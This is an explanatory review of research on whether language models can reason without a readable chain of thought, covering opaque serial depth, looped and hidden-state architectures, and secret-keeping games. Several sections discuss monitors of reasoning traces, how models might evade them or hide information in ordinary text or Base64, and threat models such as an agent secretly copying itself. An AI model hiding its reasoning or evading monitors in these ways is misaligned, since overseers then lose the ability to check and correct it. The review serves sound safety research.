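How well Astra reasons without writing varies widely between tasks. The group could estimate separate horizons for 16 benchmarks, and these ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. Detecting sabotage takes a person hours partly because there is so much to read. A transformer processes all of the text in parallel, so the human time is a poor measure of how many dependent steps the model had to take. Results on KenKen and Sudoku, where each deduction depends on earlier ones, may better indicate how many such steps the model can take.

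The lookup task tests dependent steps more directly, because each entry the model finds names the next one it has to look up. Astra made no errors even with ten lookups in a row. This is stronger evidence of long chains of unwritten reasoning than the sabotage result, although ten lookups are far fewer than the steps in a long trace.

Filler also helps Astra on some tests. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy by 12 points on competition mathematics, from a baseline of 77%, and by about 4 points on GPQA Diamond. On a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, filler lowered accuracy at several filler lengths. The run's records showed no hidden reasoning tokens in any of 71,000 answers, so the model had not written a reasoning trace out of view. Because filler improved accuracy in mathematics, estimates made without it may understate what Astra can do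 without writing out its reasoning.

### Opaque serial depth

A time horizon describes what a trained model achieves, so nobody can measure it before training. It also depends on the benchmarks, the prompt and whether the model performs as well as it can. Opaque serial depth instead measures the length of the longest chain of dependent computation that an architecture allows to run without passing through readable text.

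Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it with circuits. They break the network's computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and connect each operation to the ones that need its result. They then mark the points where readable text appears. For the stretch of computation f between such points,

Depth(f) = min over circuits C (max over paths P in C of the length of P).

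The maximum picks out the longest chain of operations in a circuit. The minimum picks out the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so writing the program clumsily doesn't add depth. The circuit must also be of reasonable size, because a huge table with an answer for every possible input could replace almost any computation with a shallow one.

For example, a tiny network might have one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first layer takes two steps, multiplying the input by a weight and applying a simple function. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps, multiplying four numbers by weights (one step), adding them in pairs (two steps) and applying the function (one step). The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

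Finding the shallowest circuit is too hard in practice, so researchers calculate an upper limit on its depth from a circuit they can write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits between 4,490 and 11,662 for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest model's limit is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens raises the limit by only 8 steps.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version, the work of Sheffield and colleagues. It allows each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which shortens the chains. The smallest Gemma 3 model then has a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490, so figures from the two versions are not comparable. For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the approximation

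depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up, where L is the number of layers, d the length of each activation vector and S the number of tokens in the text.

Redwood also requires that, for tokens to count as readable, the model must have learned their meaning by imitating human-understandable material, and later changes to its design must not turn them into a code for something else. A trace that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable. Redwood accepts this weakness because it wants developers to be able to calculate the depth before they train a model.

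For a hypothetical model with 100 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives a depth of 100 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Changing how the model passes information forward changes this depth.

| Design | Longest computation without readable text | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One forward pass | 8,600 |
| Looped transformer that runs all layers twice per token | Two passes through the layers | 17,200 |
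| Model that feeds its hidden state back 1,000 times | 1,000 forward passes | 8,600,000 |

A standard transformer can write a trace of any length without increasing its opaque depth much, since every token is a readable point. In a looped transformer, opaque depth grows with the number of loops. Looping doesn't necessarily make a model unusually deep, because 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. But a developer can increase the number of loops far more easily than the number of layers.

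The third design removes the readable point by feeding the model's top-layer activations back in as the next input, where a standard model would choose a token. Each such step adds a whole forward pass to the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that layers and tokens would not limit the chain's depth if the model had an opaque memory that lasted between conversations.

Depth is an upper limit on a model's sequential computation, but it doesn't measure how much of that computation is reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long routine that rescales 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps in total. The routine has no learned weights and can't do any planning. Redwood considers it a flaw that its definition of depth counts these steps.

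Depth also grows too slowly to explain the trend in time horizons. Redwood estimates from open models and the growth in training compute that the depth of standard transformers increases by about 22% a year. At that rate, depth would take three to four years to double, while the no-CoT horizon had been doubling every year. Most of the improvement in the horizon must therefore come from models making better use of the layers they have. The explanation for Astra's larger jump is less clear.

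### What is known about looping in Astra

The news site The Information first reported that OpenAI had changed how Astra reasons, as Marcus (2026) noted in *Red Alert* on September 2. OpenAI's researchers told Kahn that they had limited Astra's use of looping, which implies that Astra does use it, but the company has not published how many layers Astra has, which ones it repeats or how often.

OpenAI's most specific statement came from Jakub Pachocki, who said that the depth of the computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to TNW (2026), he said the aim was to prevent a race, "kicked off by confused reporting", towards models that nobody can monitor. The statement rules out the third design in the table, in which the hidden state recurs over hundreds or thousands of steps, but it does not rule out a substantial increase in depth. OpenAI's models just before Astra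 may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Redwood considers it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as they were.

People also disagree about whether the architecture made Astra harder to monitor. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher and the first author of the position paper on monitorability, attributed the change to greater intelligence, not "architecture changes". Redwood says that the cause is unclear but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, as does better text prediction. Both explanations are therefore possible for Astra, but the finding doesn't show how much each contributed.

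The effect has more support than either explanation. The Stack reported that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, summarised AISI's pre-release tests of Astra by writing that the model "can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning". The time horizons also suggest this.

### Models that reason in hidden states

Researchers have built small models of the third design. The best known method, COCONUT, starts with a model that writes out its steps and, during training, gradually replaces those steps with hidden states that the model feeds back to itself. A related method, CODI, trains a model to reason in six hidden steps by imitating a version of itself that writes its steps out. Neither method produces a readable trace, so researchers have to test directly whether the hidden steps do what the written ones did.

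Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, did this with ProsQA, the set of problems about following links between made-up categories. Each question offers two possible answers, only one of which a chain of links can reach. The researchers changed a link so that the other answer became correct. They then calculated how often a model that had been right about the original question followed the change:

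responsiveness = P(new correct answer after the change | correct answer before it).

A model that follows the links should switch its answer. In tests with GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, a version trained to write its steps switched 73% of the time. COCONUT was more accurate on the original questions but switched only 17% of the time. CODI switched 4% of the time, and a version trained to answer without reasoning switched 0.3% of the time.

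COCONUT lost much of this ability during training. Over ten rounds, its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3% even as its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. It had probably learned shortcuts that picked the right answer without following the chain. Late in training, it still answered 97% of questions correctly when an edit left the answer the same, so the edits were not just confusing it.

The researchers also replaced all the hidden steps with random noise. In a larger COCONUT model with about a billion parameters, this changed 4.75% of answers early in training and none at the end. The model's architecture allowed long hidden reasoning, but the model seemed to have stopped using it. On school mathematics problems with two possible answers, the hidden steps also lost influence during training, but they became more important when the model had to produce the number itself. Two-option tests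 may therefore understate how much a model relies on hidden reasoning.

Hidden steps that do contribute to the answer may still be readable with the right tools. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied models of this type and could translate the hidden steps into a readable line of reasoning for most correct answers, but for only a minority of incorrect ones. When the models were wrong, they may have had no coherent line of reasoning, or the method may have missed it. A supervisor would most want an explanation for the incorrect answers. All of these models are also far smaller than the ones people use, so the results don't show how readable a large model's hidden reasoning would be.

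### Does a task that needs a trace produce an informative one?

The main argument for relying on traces depends on the limits of unwritten reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe risks from AI require sophisticated planning, and that a standard transformer has to pass long chains of planning through its text. If a model can't do a task without a trace, the trace must contain something the task requires. A reader should then learn more from it than from a trace for a question the model could have answered immediately.

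Complexity theory gives some support to the first half of this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a 1987 result about planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If widely believed conjectures are true, no shallow circuit can solve this problem in general, so a model of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. Like other results of this kind, it applies as problems grow without limit and gives no threshold for a particular plan.

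To test whether a model that needs a trace can hide what it is doing, researchers choose a task that the model can do only with a trace, and ask it to do the task without a monitor detecting this from the text. If needing the trace prevents the model from hiding, it should either fail at the task or be detected. Emmons and colleagues ran such tests in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), as did METR in its work on whether traces are informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models in both studies struggled to avoid detection while performing well.

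Two other results agree with this. Dhoot's replication found almost no silent hint-following when a hint required a calculation, and R1 reached its answers early on easy questions but gradually on hard ones. These comparisons are less direct, because easy and hard questions differ in more than whether the model needs to write.

The 2025 studies by Emmons and METR together make a good case that traces improve when a model needs to write out its reasoning. But this holds only for tasks the model can't do without writing, and a task that required the models of that time to write may not require Astra to. Without a trace, GPT-5.5 failed more than a third of the lookup problems, so a monitor could have expected it to write down the intermediate entries in many of those cases. Astra solves all of the same problems without writing anything, so it doesn't need to show its steps.

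There is also no single task length at which a trace becomes necessary. Astra needs one for number puzzles that take a person a minute, but not for some tasks that take a person hours. Anyone relying on an agent needing a trace to do something dangerous, such as secretly copying itself to another computer, would have to measure how well it does the relevant planning without one, because a general time horizon is a poor substitute for that measurement.

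One worry about agents is that a long task can take thousands of tokens, and the model can do some unwritten reasoning at each one. But in a standard transformer, the limited number of layers keeps this reasoning from joining into one long hidden chain. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it down in some form or work it out again. Looping the layers weakens this restriction in proportion to the extra depth, and feeding the hidden state back into the model removes it.

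The argument is weakest on the form in which the model writes the result. If the model has to write the result down, the text must carry that information, but a reader may not recognise it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory hide information in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect it, and they expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed. The argument therefore also depends on models continuing to use words roughly as people do.

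Some harmful actions need no long reasoning. Redwood acknowledges this and bases its argument on plans a model would have to develop and revise over many steps, such as starting an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company that runs it. AISI takes a similar view of Astra's generation of models. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

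## Can a model hold an unstated choice across a conversation?

The unwritten reasoning described so far happens while a model prepares a single answer. To pursue a hidden plan over many turns, a model would also have to make a choice, leave it unstated and act on it consistently later. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this ability latent state persistence. They test it with games in which one player thinks of something and the other asks questions about it.

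Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot playing twenty questions never commits to an object. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits, whereas a person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one again.

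### Adding up the "yes" answers

In Huang and colleagues' number guessing game, the user asks the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it. The model's reply is fixed and says that it has thought of one. The user then asks, "Is the number you're thinking of i?" for one value of i. The researchers ran each of the ten questions 200 times, each time in a new conversation.

Suppose a player fixes a number x before hearing the question and answers honestly. The player says yes only if i = x, so the probability of a "yes" to question i is the probability that the player picked i. Adding these up gives

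Σᵢ P(yes | question i) = Σᵢ P(x = i) = 1,

because the player must have picked exactly one of the ten numbers. The player may prefer some numbers to others. Someone who picks 7 half the time and 3 the other half has two "yes" probabilities of 0.5 and eight of zero, which still add up to 1. Huang and colleagues call the measured sum the Empirical State Mass (ESM). If it is far from 1, the player either had no fixed number or did not answer honestly.

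The table shows how many times in 200 trials the August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to each number:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of a "yes" to 7 was 121/200, or 0.605. The ten counts add up to 217, which gives an ESM of 217/200, or 1.085. Most of the other 16 models scored far below 1.

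| Model | ESM |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.045 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.005 |
| Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |

The paper gives the remaining model, o1-mini, a score of −0.005, which is impossible for a sum of probabilities and is presumably a misprint.

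A model that scores 0 has answered "no" to all ten numbers, although it was supposed to have chosen one of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models estimate how likely a guess is to be right. With ten numbers to choose from, the correct answer to any one guess is usually "no".

GPT-4o's score close to 1 appears to be a coincidence. A player with a fixed number would score 1 whatever the range, but the same version of GPT-4o scored 2.18 when choosing from 1 to 3, 2.025 from 1 to 9, and 0.08 from 1 to 20. When the only options were 1 and 2, it denied both every time.

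### What a total of 1 leaves open

A player who ignores the game and says yes at random one time in ten also gets a total of 1. A total of 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a player is honest and has a fixed number.

Transformers allow a stricter test because the text before the question is identical in every trial, so the cached activations are identical too, apart from tiny rounding differences. If GPT-4o had stored a number in them, it would have been the same number every time, and GPT-4o should have answered yes almost always to that number and almost never to the other nine. Instead, its yes answers were spread across several numbers. A person could produce that spread by picking a different number in each game, but in GPT-4o it is evidence against a stored number, even though the yes rates add up to nearly 1.

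When the researchers made the sampling less random, GPT-4o's yes answers became more concentrated on a single number. At a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most probable token, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials and to 6 in 8.5%. This is still weak evidence that it had stored a 7. People asked for a number tend to say 7, and a model that has learned this could judge 7 the most likely pick each time it is asked, without having stored a choice. Answers alone can't distinguish these explanations, which is a reason to measure persistence in the activations as well.

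A low total doesn't prove that the model stored no number. The model could store 7 but answer "no" when asked about it, because it treats the game as requiring secrecy. It could also represent the number only in a late layer, which earlier layers at later positions can't access. A total near 0 does show that whatever the model stored did not lead it to answer "yes" truthfully.

Reasoning models raise a further problem because they can pick a number in the trace they write after the question arrives. If R1 picked a number in each new trace without regard to the question and then answered honestly, it would score 1 without having stored anything beforehand. Its score of 0.640 may therefore reflect how it plays the game in its trace more than what it held before the question.

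### Choosing a number and storing it

*There is no one there*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a test by Gunnar Zarncke that removes random sampling. The software always takes the most probable token, so two conversations are identical until the user asks different questions. A Mistral model's answers put its secret number above 50 in one conversation and at 50 or below in the other. The essay reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model in Huang and colleagues' study.

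A commenter objected that the test combines two abilities, picking a number at random and storing it. Sampling is a transformer's only built-in source of randomness, and the test removes it. The objection is fair for random picking, but a model could still pick a number by a fixed rule, and no single number fits both of Mistral's answers.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tests two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and separates making a secret choice from recalling one already in the text. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the models to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their probability over all ten. When the prompt instead told them that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In a third version, Shkolnikov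 had the models sample a choice and added it to the conversation, and their later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

Both models could therefore keep to a secret once it was in the text, but they failed when they had to choose one without writing it. Shkolnikov argues that no choice specific to one run of the game can exist after "DONE", because every run has the same text up to that point. The prompt could still fix a choice that is the same in every run, but if the models had made one, it had little effect on their answers.

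The same argument affects how to interpret an earlier study of "goal drift". In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they asked the model for its number in a separate copy of the conversation. The drift rate is the share of turns on which this answer changed. It was 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning. When the options were named things instead of numbers, the rates fell to 23% and 12%. Reasoning raised the drift rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

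Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as shifts in an internal goal. Shkolnikov replies that the question is new text and the answer shows only which option the model favours after reading it, so there need not have been an earlier goal. In Shkolnikov's version of the game, answers drifted in much the same way when the model had made no choice, and the drift almost disappeared when the prompt stated a choice.

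A training experiment by Luo and colleagues also suggests that a model can give a stable answer to this question without holding a stable choice. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its answers close to the first one it gave. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the model's yes-or-no answers still contradicted one another in every dialogue, as they had before training.

### Twenty questions, extended to 250

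Huang and colleagues' second test, the Yes-No Game, looks for such contradictions. GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini secretly picks an object, and the questions compare it with other objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. There are 60 objects in the game and up to 250 questions. After question t, the feasible set is

Sₜ = {x : x is consistent with every answer so far}.

The model has contradicted itself once this set is empty. Suppose it says its object is heavier than an elephant. In the paper's ranking by weight, this leaves only a train. If the model later says the object is lighter than a cat, the set is empty.

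A player who remembers the object needs only one comparison per question, but one who doesn't has to check each new answer against all the previous ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. Huang and colleagues therefore expected models without a stored object to contradict themselves eventually. They ran 200 games in each version and recorded the mean number of steps to a contradiction and the pass rate, the share of games that reached 250 questions without a contradiction.

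| Version of the game | Mean steps to contradiction | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.43 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, given the correct rankings | 55.34 | 3% |
| GPT-4o, told its object at every step | 68.33 | 21% |
| GPT-4o, given both | 87.81 | 27.5% |

The table only weakly supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the last row, that the main difficulty is remembering the object. When the prompt stated the object at every step, GPT-4o had nothing to remember, yet it still contradicted itself in 79% of games, and its mean number of steps fell slightly. When the prompt also gave the rankings, the model only had to look up and compare two positions, but it still failed in 72.5% of games.

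Mistakes in single comparisons can account for many of these failures, because the game is so long. If each question carried a constant 0.62% risk of a contradiction, a player would complete 250 questions only about 21% of the time, or in 42 games out of 200. The best evidence that the model had no object in mind is the modest difference between that rate and the observed 13.5%, or 27 games.

Models contradict themselves much less in shorter games. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), models chose a secret word from a list of 80 to 100 nouns and answered up to 20 questions about it. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of games, and the cheapest model in the same family did so in 82.5%. The games often ended well before 20 questions. Those with Gemini 2.5, for example, lasted 6.3 turns on average.

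The Gemini models rarely gave incompatible answers, but that doesn't show they had a word in mind. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also avoid contradictions by checking each new answer against the conversation. A model that gets better at this will last longer in the Yes-No Game without storing an object, so a high pass rate in newer models would not settle whether they store one.

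In *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, Hoza (2025) tried to hold the model to its unstated choice. Hoza asked the model to think of a number between 100 and 1,000, transform it by simple arithmetic and state only the result. The model then answered yes-or-no questions before revealing the number and the calculation. Across tens of thousands of trials with four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Hoza found no sharp drop in performance with up to 9 or 11 questions.

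Stating the result narrows the options, but the model can still choose the secret afterwards. In Hoza's sample conversation, the model gives the result as 1,560, states that the first digit of its number is even, and then gives the calculation as 390 times 4. The multiplication is right, but the first digit of 390 is odd. Multiplying 260 by 6 would have matched both the result and the statement about the first digit, and a model could find that solution at the end without having chosen 260 at the start.

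### A trick with four unstated numbers

Huang and colleagues' third test requires the model to change its secret as well as keep it. The user asks the model to think of four numbers and then gives a series of instructions, based on a magic trick, for rearranging and removing them. At one point the model sets a number aside. If it follows the instructions correctly, the last remaining number is always the same as the one set aside. With 2, 5, 8 and 3, one version of the trick runs as follows:

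1. Repeat the list: 2 5 8 3 2 5 8 3.
2. Move the first number to the end: 5 8 3 2 5 8 3 2.
3. Move the first three numbers into the middle: 2 5 5 8 3 8 3 2.
4. Set the first number, 2, aside: 5 5 8 3 8 3 2.
5. Move the first number into the middle: 5 8 5 3 8 3 2.
6. Remove the first three numbers: 3 8 3 2.
7. Move the first number to the end seven times: 2 3 8 3.
8. Remove the second number and move the first to the end, three times: 2.

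Repeating the list ensures that the first and last numbers match after step 3. The trick sets one of them aside, and the remaining steps remove every number except the other. The researchers vary how many numbers the model moves or removes, but the two numbers always match. The score is the share of 150 trials in which the model reports the same number for both.

Without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-405B succeeded in 26% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 13.3%. The other nine models with a score each succeeded in at most 8 of 150 trials (5.3%). GPT-4.1 often refused, objecting that the user had given it no numbers. When asked to reason step by step, models scored between 3.3% and 32.7%. Among the reasoning models, o4-mini scored 36%, o1-mini 50%, QwQ 90%, o3-mini 96.7% and R1 100%.

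Huang and colleagues don't credit the reasoning models with latent state persistence, because these models can write the numbers down in their traces. The low scores without a trace are harder to interpret, because a model could fail either because it never chose four numbers or because it can't do so many rearrangements without writing. Giving it the starting numbers while still forbidding written reasoning would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such control. A related task, keeping a running total of numbers the user supplies, also doesn't require the model to choose anything.

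Some successes may also be luck. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number 7. A model that tends to say 7 whenever it needs a number will sometimes give two matching answers without having followed the trick.

### Hangman and discarded reasoning

A reasoning model can write a secret word in its trace, where the user doesn't see it, but it can use the word in the next turn only if the trace is still in its input. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns, so a model that picked a word in its first trace has to continue the game without that word. The paper documents failed games of hangman in Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT with GPT-5.1.

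They also offer a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation can't both keep a fixed secret hidden and answer consistently with it. Two games of hangman can have the same guesses and replies so far but different secret words. If the next letter guessed is in only one of the words, the correct replies differ. But the model receives the same text in both games, so its probability of giving each reply is the same in both.

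The proof doesn't fully support the theorem. A model that always used the word "planet" could answer every guess correctly from the public conversation alone, and a player who didn't know this would still have to work out the word. The proof shows only that a model can't hold different secrets in identical conversations, as does Shkolnikov's argument about "DONE".

Baldelli and colleagues' experiments show that models don't solve the problem by always using the same secret. They tested four open reasoning models on hangman and on a game in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In the first copy they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the conversation so far. A model passed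 if it confirmed the secret it had revealed in the first copy and rejected the other candidates.

| What the model keeps between turns | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All of its private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover the four models. Qwen3-32B scored lowest in the diagnosis game with private text, and it often gave away its chosen illness in the public conversation. Four existing chatbot memory systems did little better than the public conversation alone, because they were designed to retrieve what had appeared in a conversation, not to save a secret the model had just invented. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B tended to deny every candidate, including the one it had revealed, while GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several words in the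 same game of hangman.

The private note was usually under 100 tokens long, so a model needs little text to keep track of its choice. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue or put it in the visible conversation in encoded form. For the second option, a commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests having the model write its choice in Base64, an encoding that most people can't read at sight.

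For someone monitoring an agent, it matters whether a choice could have gone differently with the same input. If a standard transformer chooses at random between two plans, the choice has to enter the text through sampling, though perhaps only as a code or a slight difference in wording. If the model would always adopt the same plan given the same input, the plan doesn't have to appear in the text, because the model can work it out again from the input at each step.

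## How running totals and evidence build up inside a model

A secret number has to stay the same for a whole game, but much of what an agent tracks changes as it works, such as a budget, a count of failed tests or the balance of evidence for a diagnosis. A state accumulates if its value after step t depends on its previous value and on the new input:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

A state that only persists keeps the same value from one step to the next (sₜ = sₜ₋₁). Empirical State Mass tests for such a fixed value, so it can't measure accumulation.

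Suppose a model reads letters one at a time and has to identify whether A or B is more common. It could keep a counter that goes up by 1 for each A and down by 1 for each B. It could also keep a weighted sum, for example by multiplying the old total by 0.8 before adding or subtracting 1 for each new letter, so that older letters count for less.

| Letter | A | A | A | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
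| Counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fading sum | 1 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 0.95 | −0.24 |

The counter ends above zero, which correctly indicates A, but the fading sum ends below zero, which indicates B, because the last two letters outweigh the first three.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model kept a counter, because all five letters are still in its input. The model could wait until the end and compute 3 − 2 = 1 from them. It could also get −0.24 at the end by giving recent letters more weight.

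A standard transformer can't pass a running total from letter to letter indefinitely without writing it out, because each unwritten update uses at least one layer and the number of layers is fixed. But each position can compute its own total by attending to all the earlier letters in parallel. A probe might therefore find the correct count at every letter even if the model never computed any count from the previous one.

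### Which letters affect the answer

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave this letter task to seven models that use at most 12 billion parameters per token. Each turn of the conversation showed one letter, and the researchers filled in the model's reply as "WAIT" until the last turn. The standard version had 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. After the last letter, the model either answered immediately or reasoned first.

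To estimate how much each position mattered, they coded the letter at position i as xᵢ = +1 or −1 and fitted a regression to up to 200 sequences per model and condition:

y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + ε.

Here y is the difference between the model's final scores for the two letters, b is a constant preference for one of them, and ε is the error. The weight wᵢ measures how strongly a letter at position i moves the answer. Correct counting gives every position the same weight. If the last letter had a weight of 0.50 and the tenth 0.05, the last letter would influence the answer ten times as much as the tenth.

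When the models answered immediately, the last few letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little, and those in the middle had almost none. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, these answers were worse than guessing in five of the seven conditions. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they performed better and the letters had nearly equal influence.

The reasoning traces suggest why. In the examples Xue and colleagues examined, the model went back through the letters in order, writing down intermediate counts, and attended partly to those counts when it gave its final answer. Traces also got longer as the number of letters grew, as they would if the model recounted from the beginning each time. The researchers conclude that reasoning probably builds a total that the model lacks when it answers immediately.

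That conclusion is plausible for the total written in the text, but there is weaker evidence that the models had no hidden total beforehand. When the models answered immediately, they attended most to the last letter, which is also where a finished running count would be. Xue and colleagues did not probe the activations for such a count, and they acknowledge that the models may have had one and used it badly.

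The regression can't settle this either. In a simple model of fading evidence, a letter seen at time t affects the answer at time T in proportion to

w(t) × exp[−(T − t)/τ],

where w(t) is the weight the letter had when it arrived and τ is how long the total lasts. If τ is 10 turns, a letter seen ten turns before the end has lost 63% of its effect. The regression measures only the product, so it can't distinguish a total that fades from one that gave early letters little weight to begin with. A model that kept no total and neglected the early letters when it re-read them could produce the same pattern.

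### Where updating breaks down

A model may fail at a running total because it can't find the starting value, can't do the arithmetic or can't combine many changes. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these problems with a program that generates scorekeeping exercises. Leo might start with 15 points, receive 2 from Carol, lose 2 and then lose 3, which leaves 12. Each main exercise involves three people and three to seven changes, and longer exercises have up to 100 changes. The model has to reply with a single number and can write at most 16 tokens.

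They tested 18 models without reasoning traces, from a Granite model with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task | Accuracy across all models |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic change | 84.9% |
| 3–7 updates that assign a new label, such as a colour | 90.0% |
| 3–7 changes to a score | 31.7% |
| The same 3–7 changes, with written steps | 88.0% |

Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three changes to 0.8% with 100. With 50 or more changes, no model got more than 2 of 20 exercises right. Accuracy depended partly on how many of the changes involved the person in the question. In the main exercises, it was 52.4% when one change involved that person and 18.2% when four or more did.

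The label task is easier because a new colour replaces the old one, so the model only has to find the latest assignment. For a closer comparison, Hou and colleagues rewrote score exercises so that the changes applied to people the question didn't ask about, which made the starting scores the right answers. Accuracy was 9 to 28 percentage points higher on the rewritten exercises, depending on how many people the question asked about. Llama-3.3-70B got 53 of 60 right when the scores it was asked for stayed the same and only 4 of 60 when they changed, so finding the values was not its main difficulty.

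Even so, this control doesn't test storage inside the model. The prompt tells the model that it can't refer back to the starting scores, but they remain in its input, so the model can copy them.

The 16-token limit also makes some models look much worse than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 on the main exercises because the limit cut off every response. With 512 tokens and the same instructions, it got all 60 right if the last number in each response counted as the answer. But the limit can't explain most of the failures on long sequences. With 100 changes, 326 of the 360 responses followed the format by giving a single number, but that number was wrong.

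These results show where models become unreliable at tracking a score without writing it down. As Hou and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show whether the models update a total as they read or add everything up at the end. Both methods give the same final score, because it is the starting score plus all the gains and minus all the losses, in any order. More changes would also make either method harder.

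### Counts that the trace doesn't explain

Written steps help a model keep score because the numbered line for each change lets it keep its place. Dai and Fan (2026) removed this help in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* by asking models to count identical items, such as a long row of "a"s separated by commas. They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact count most of the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

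Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 lost count at 89 identical items but could apply a list of 320 separate additions and subtractions to a starting number. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can write "37" but can't identify afterwards which of the identical items was the 37th.

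They also read 697 traces that led to wrong counts. In 434 of them, nobody could derive the returned number from the visible reasoning. They sorted all 697 by how the count failed:

| Type of failure | Typical example | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer separate from the reasoning | The trace names a number first, then every "check" agrees with it | 104 |
| Counting its own output | The model writes a numbered list that runs past the real end or stops at a round number | 247 |
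| A real count with a slip | The model counts in groups but gets the size of the last group wrong | 151 |
| No final answer delivered | The model recounts until it runs out of tokens, or leaves the result in its trace | 195 |

Not all of the 434 traces are evidence of a hidden total. Some were cut off, which alone makes the answer impossible to derive. Others contained a number that could have been a guess. In this second group, the model even seems to have lost track of the input, since it was counting items it had just generated.

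Correct answers are more suggestive. Of 80 correct answers at lengths beyond the model's capacity, 30 had no actual count in the trace. One model with a capacity of 132 stopped its tally at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Dai and Fan conclude that the model had the count without counting in its trace.

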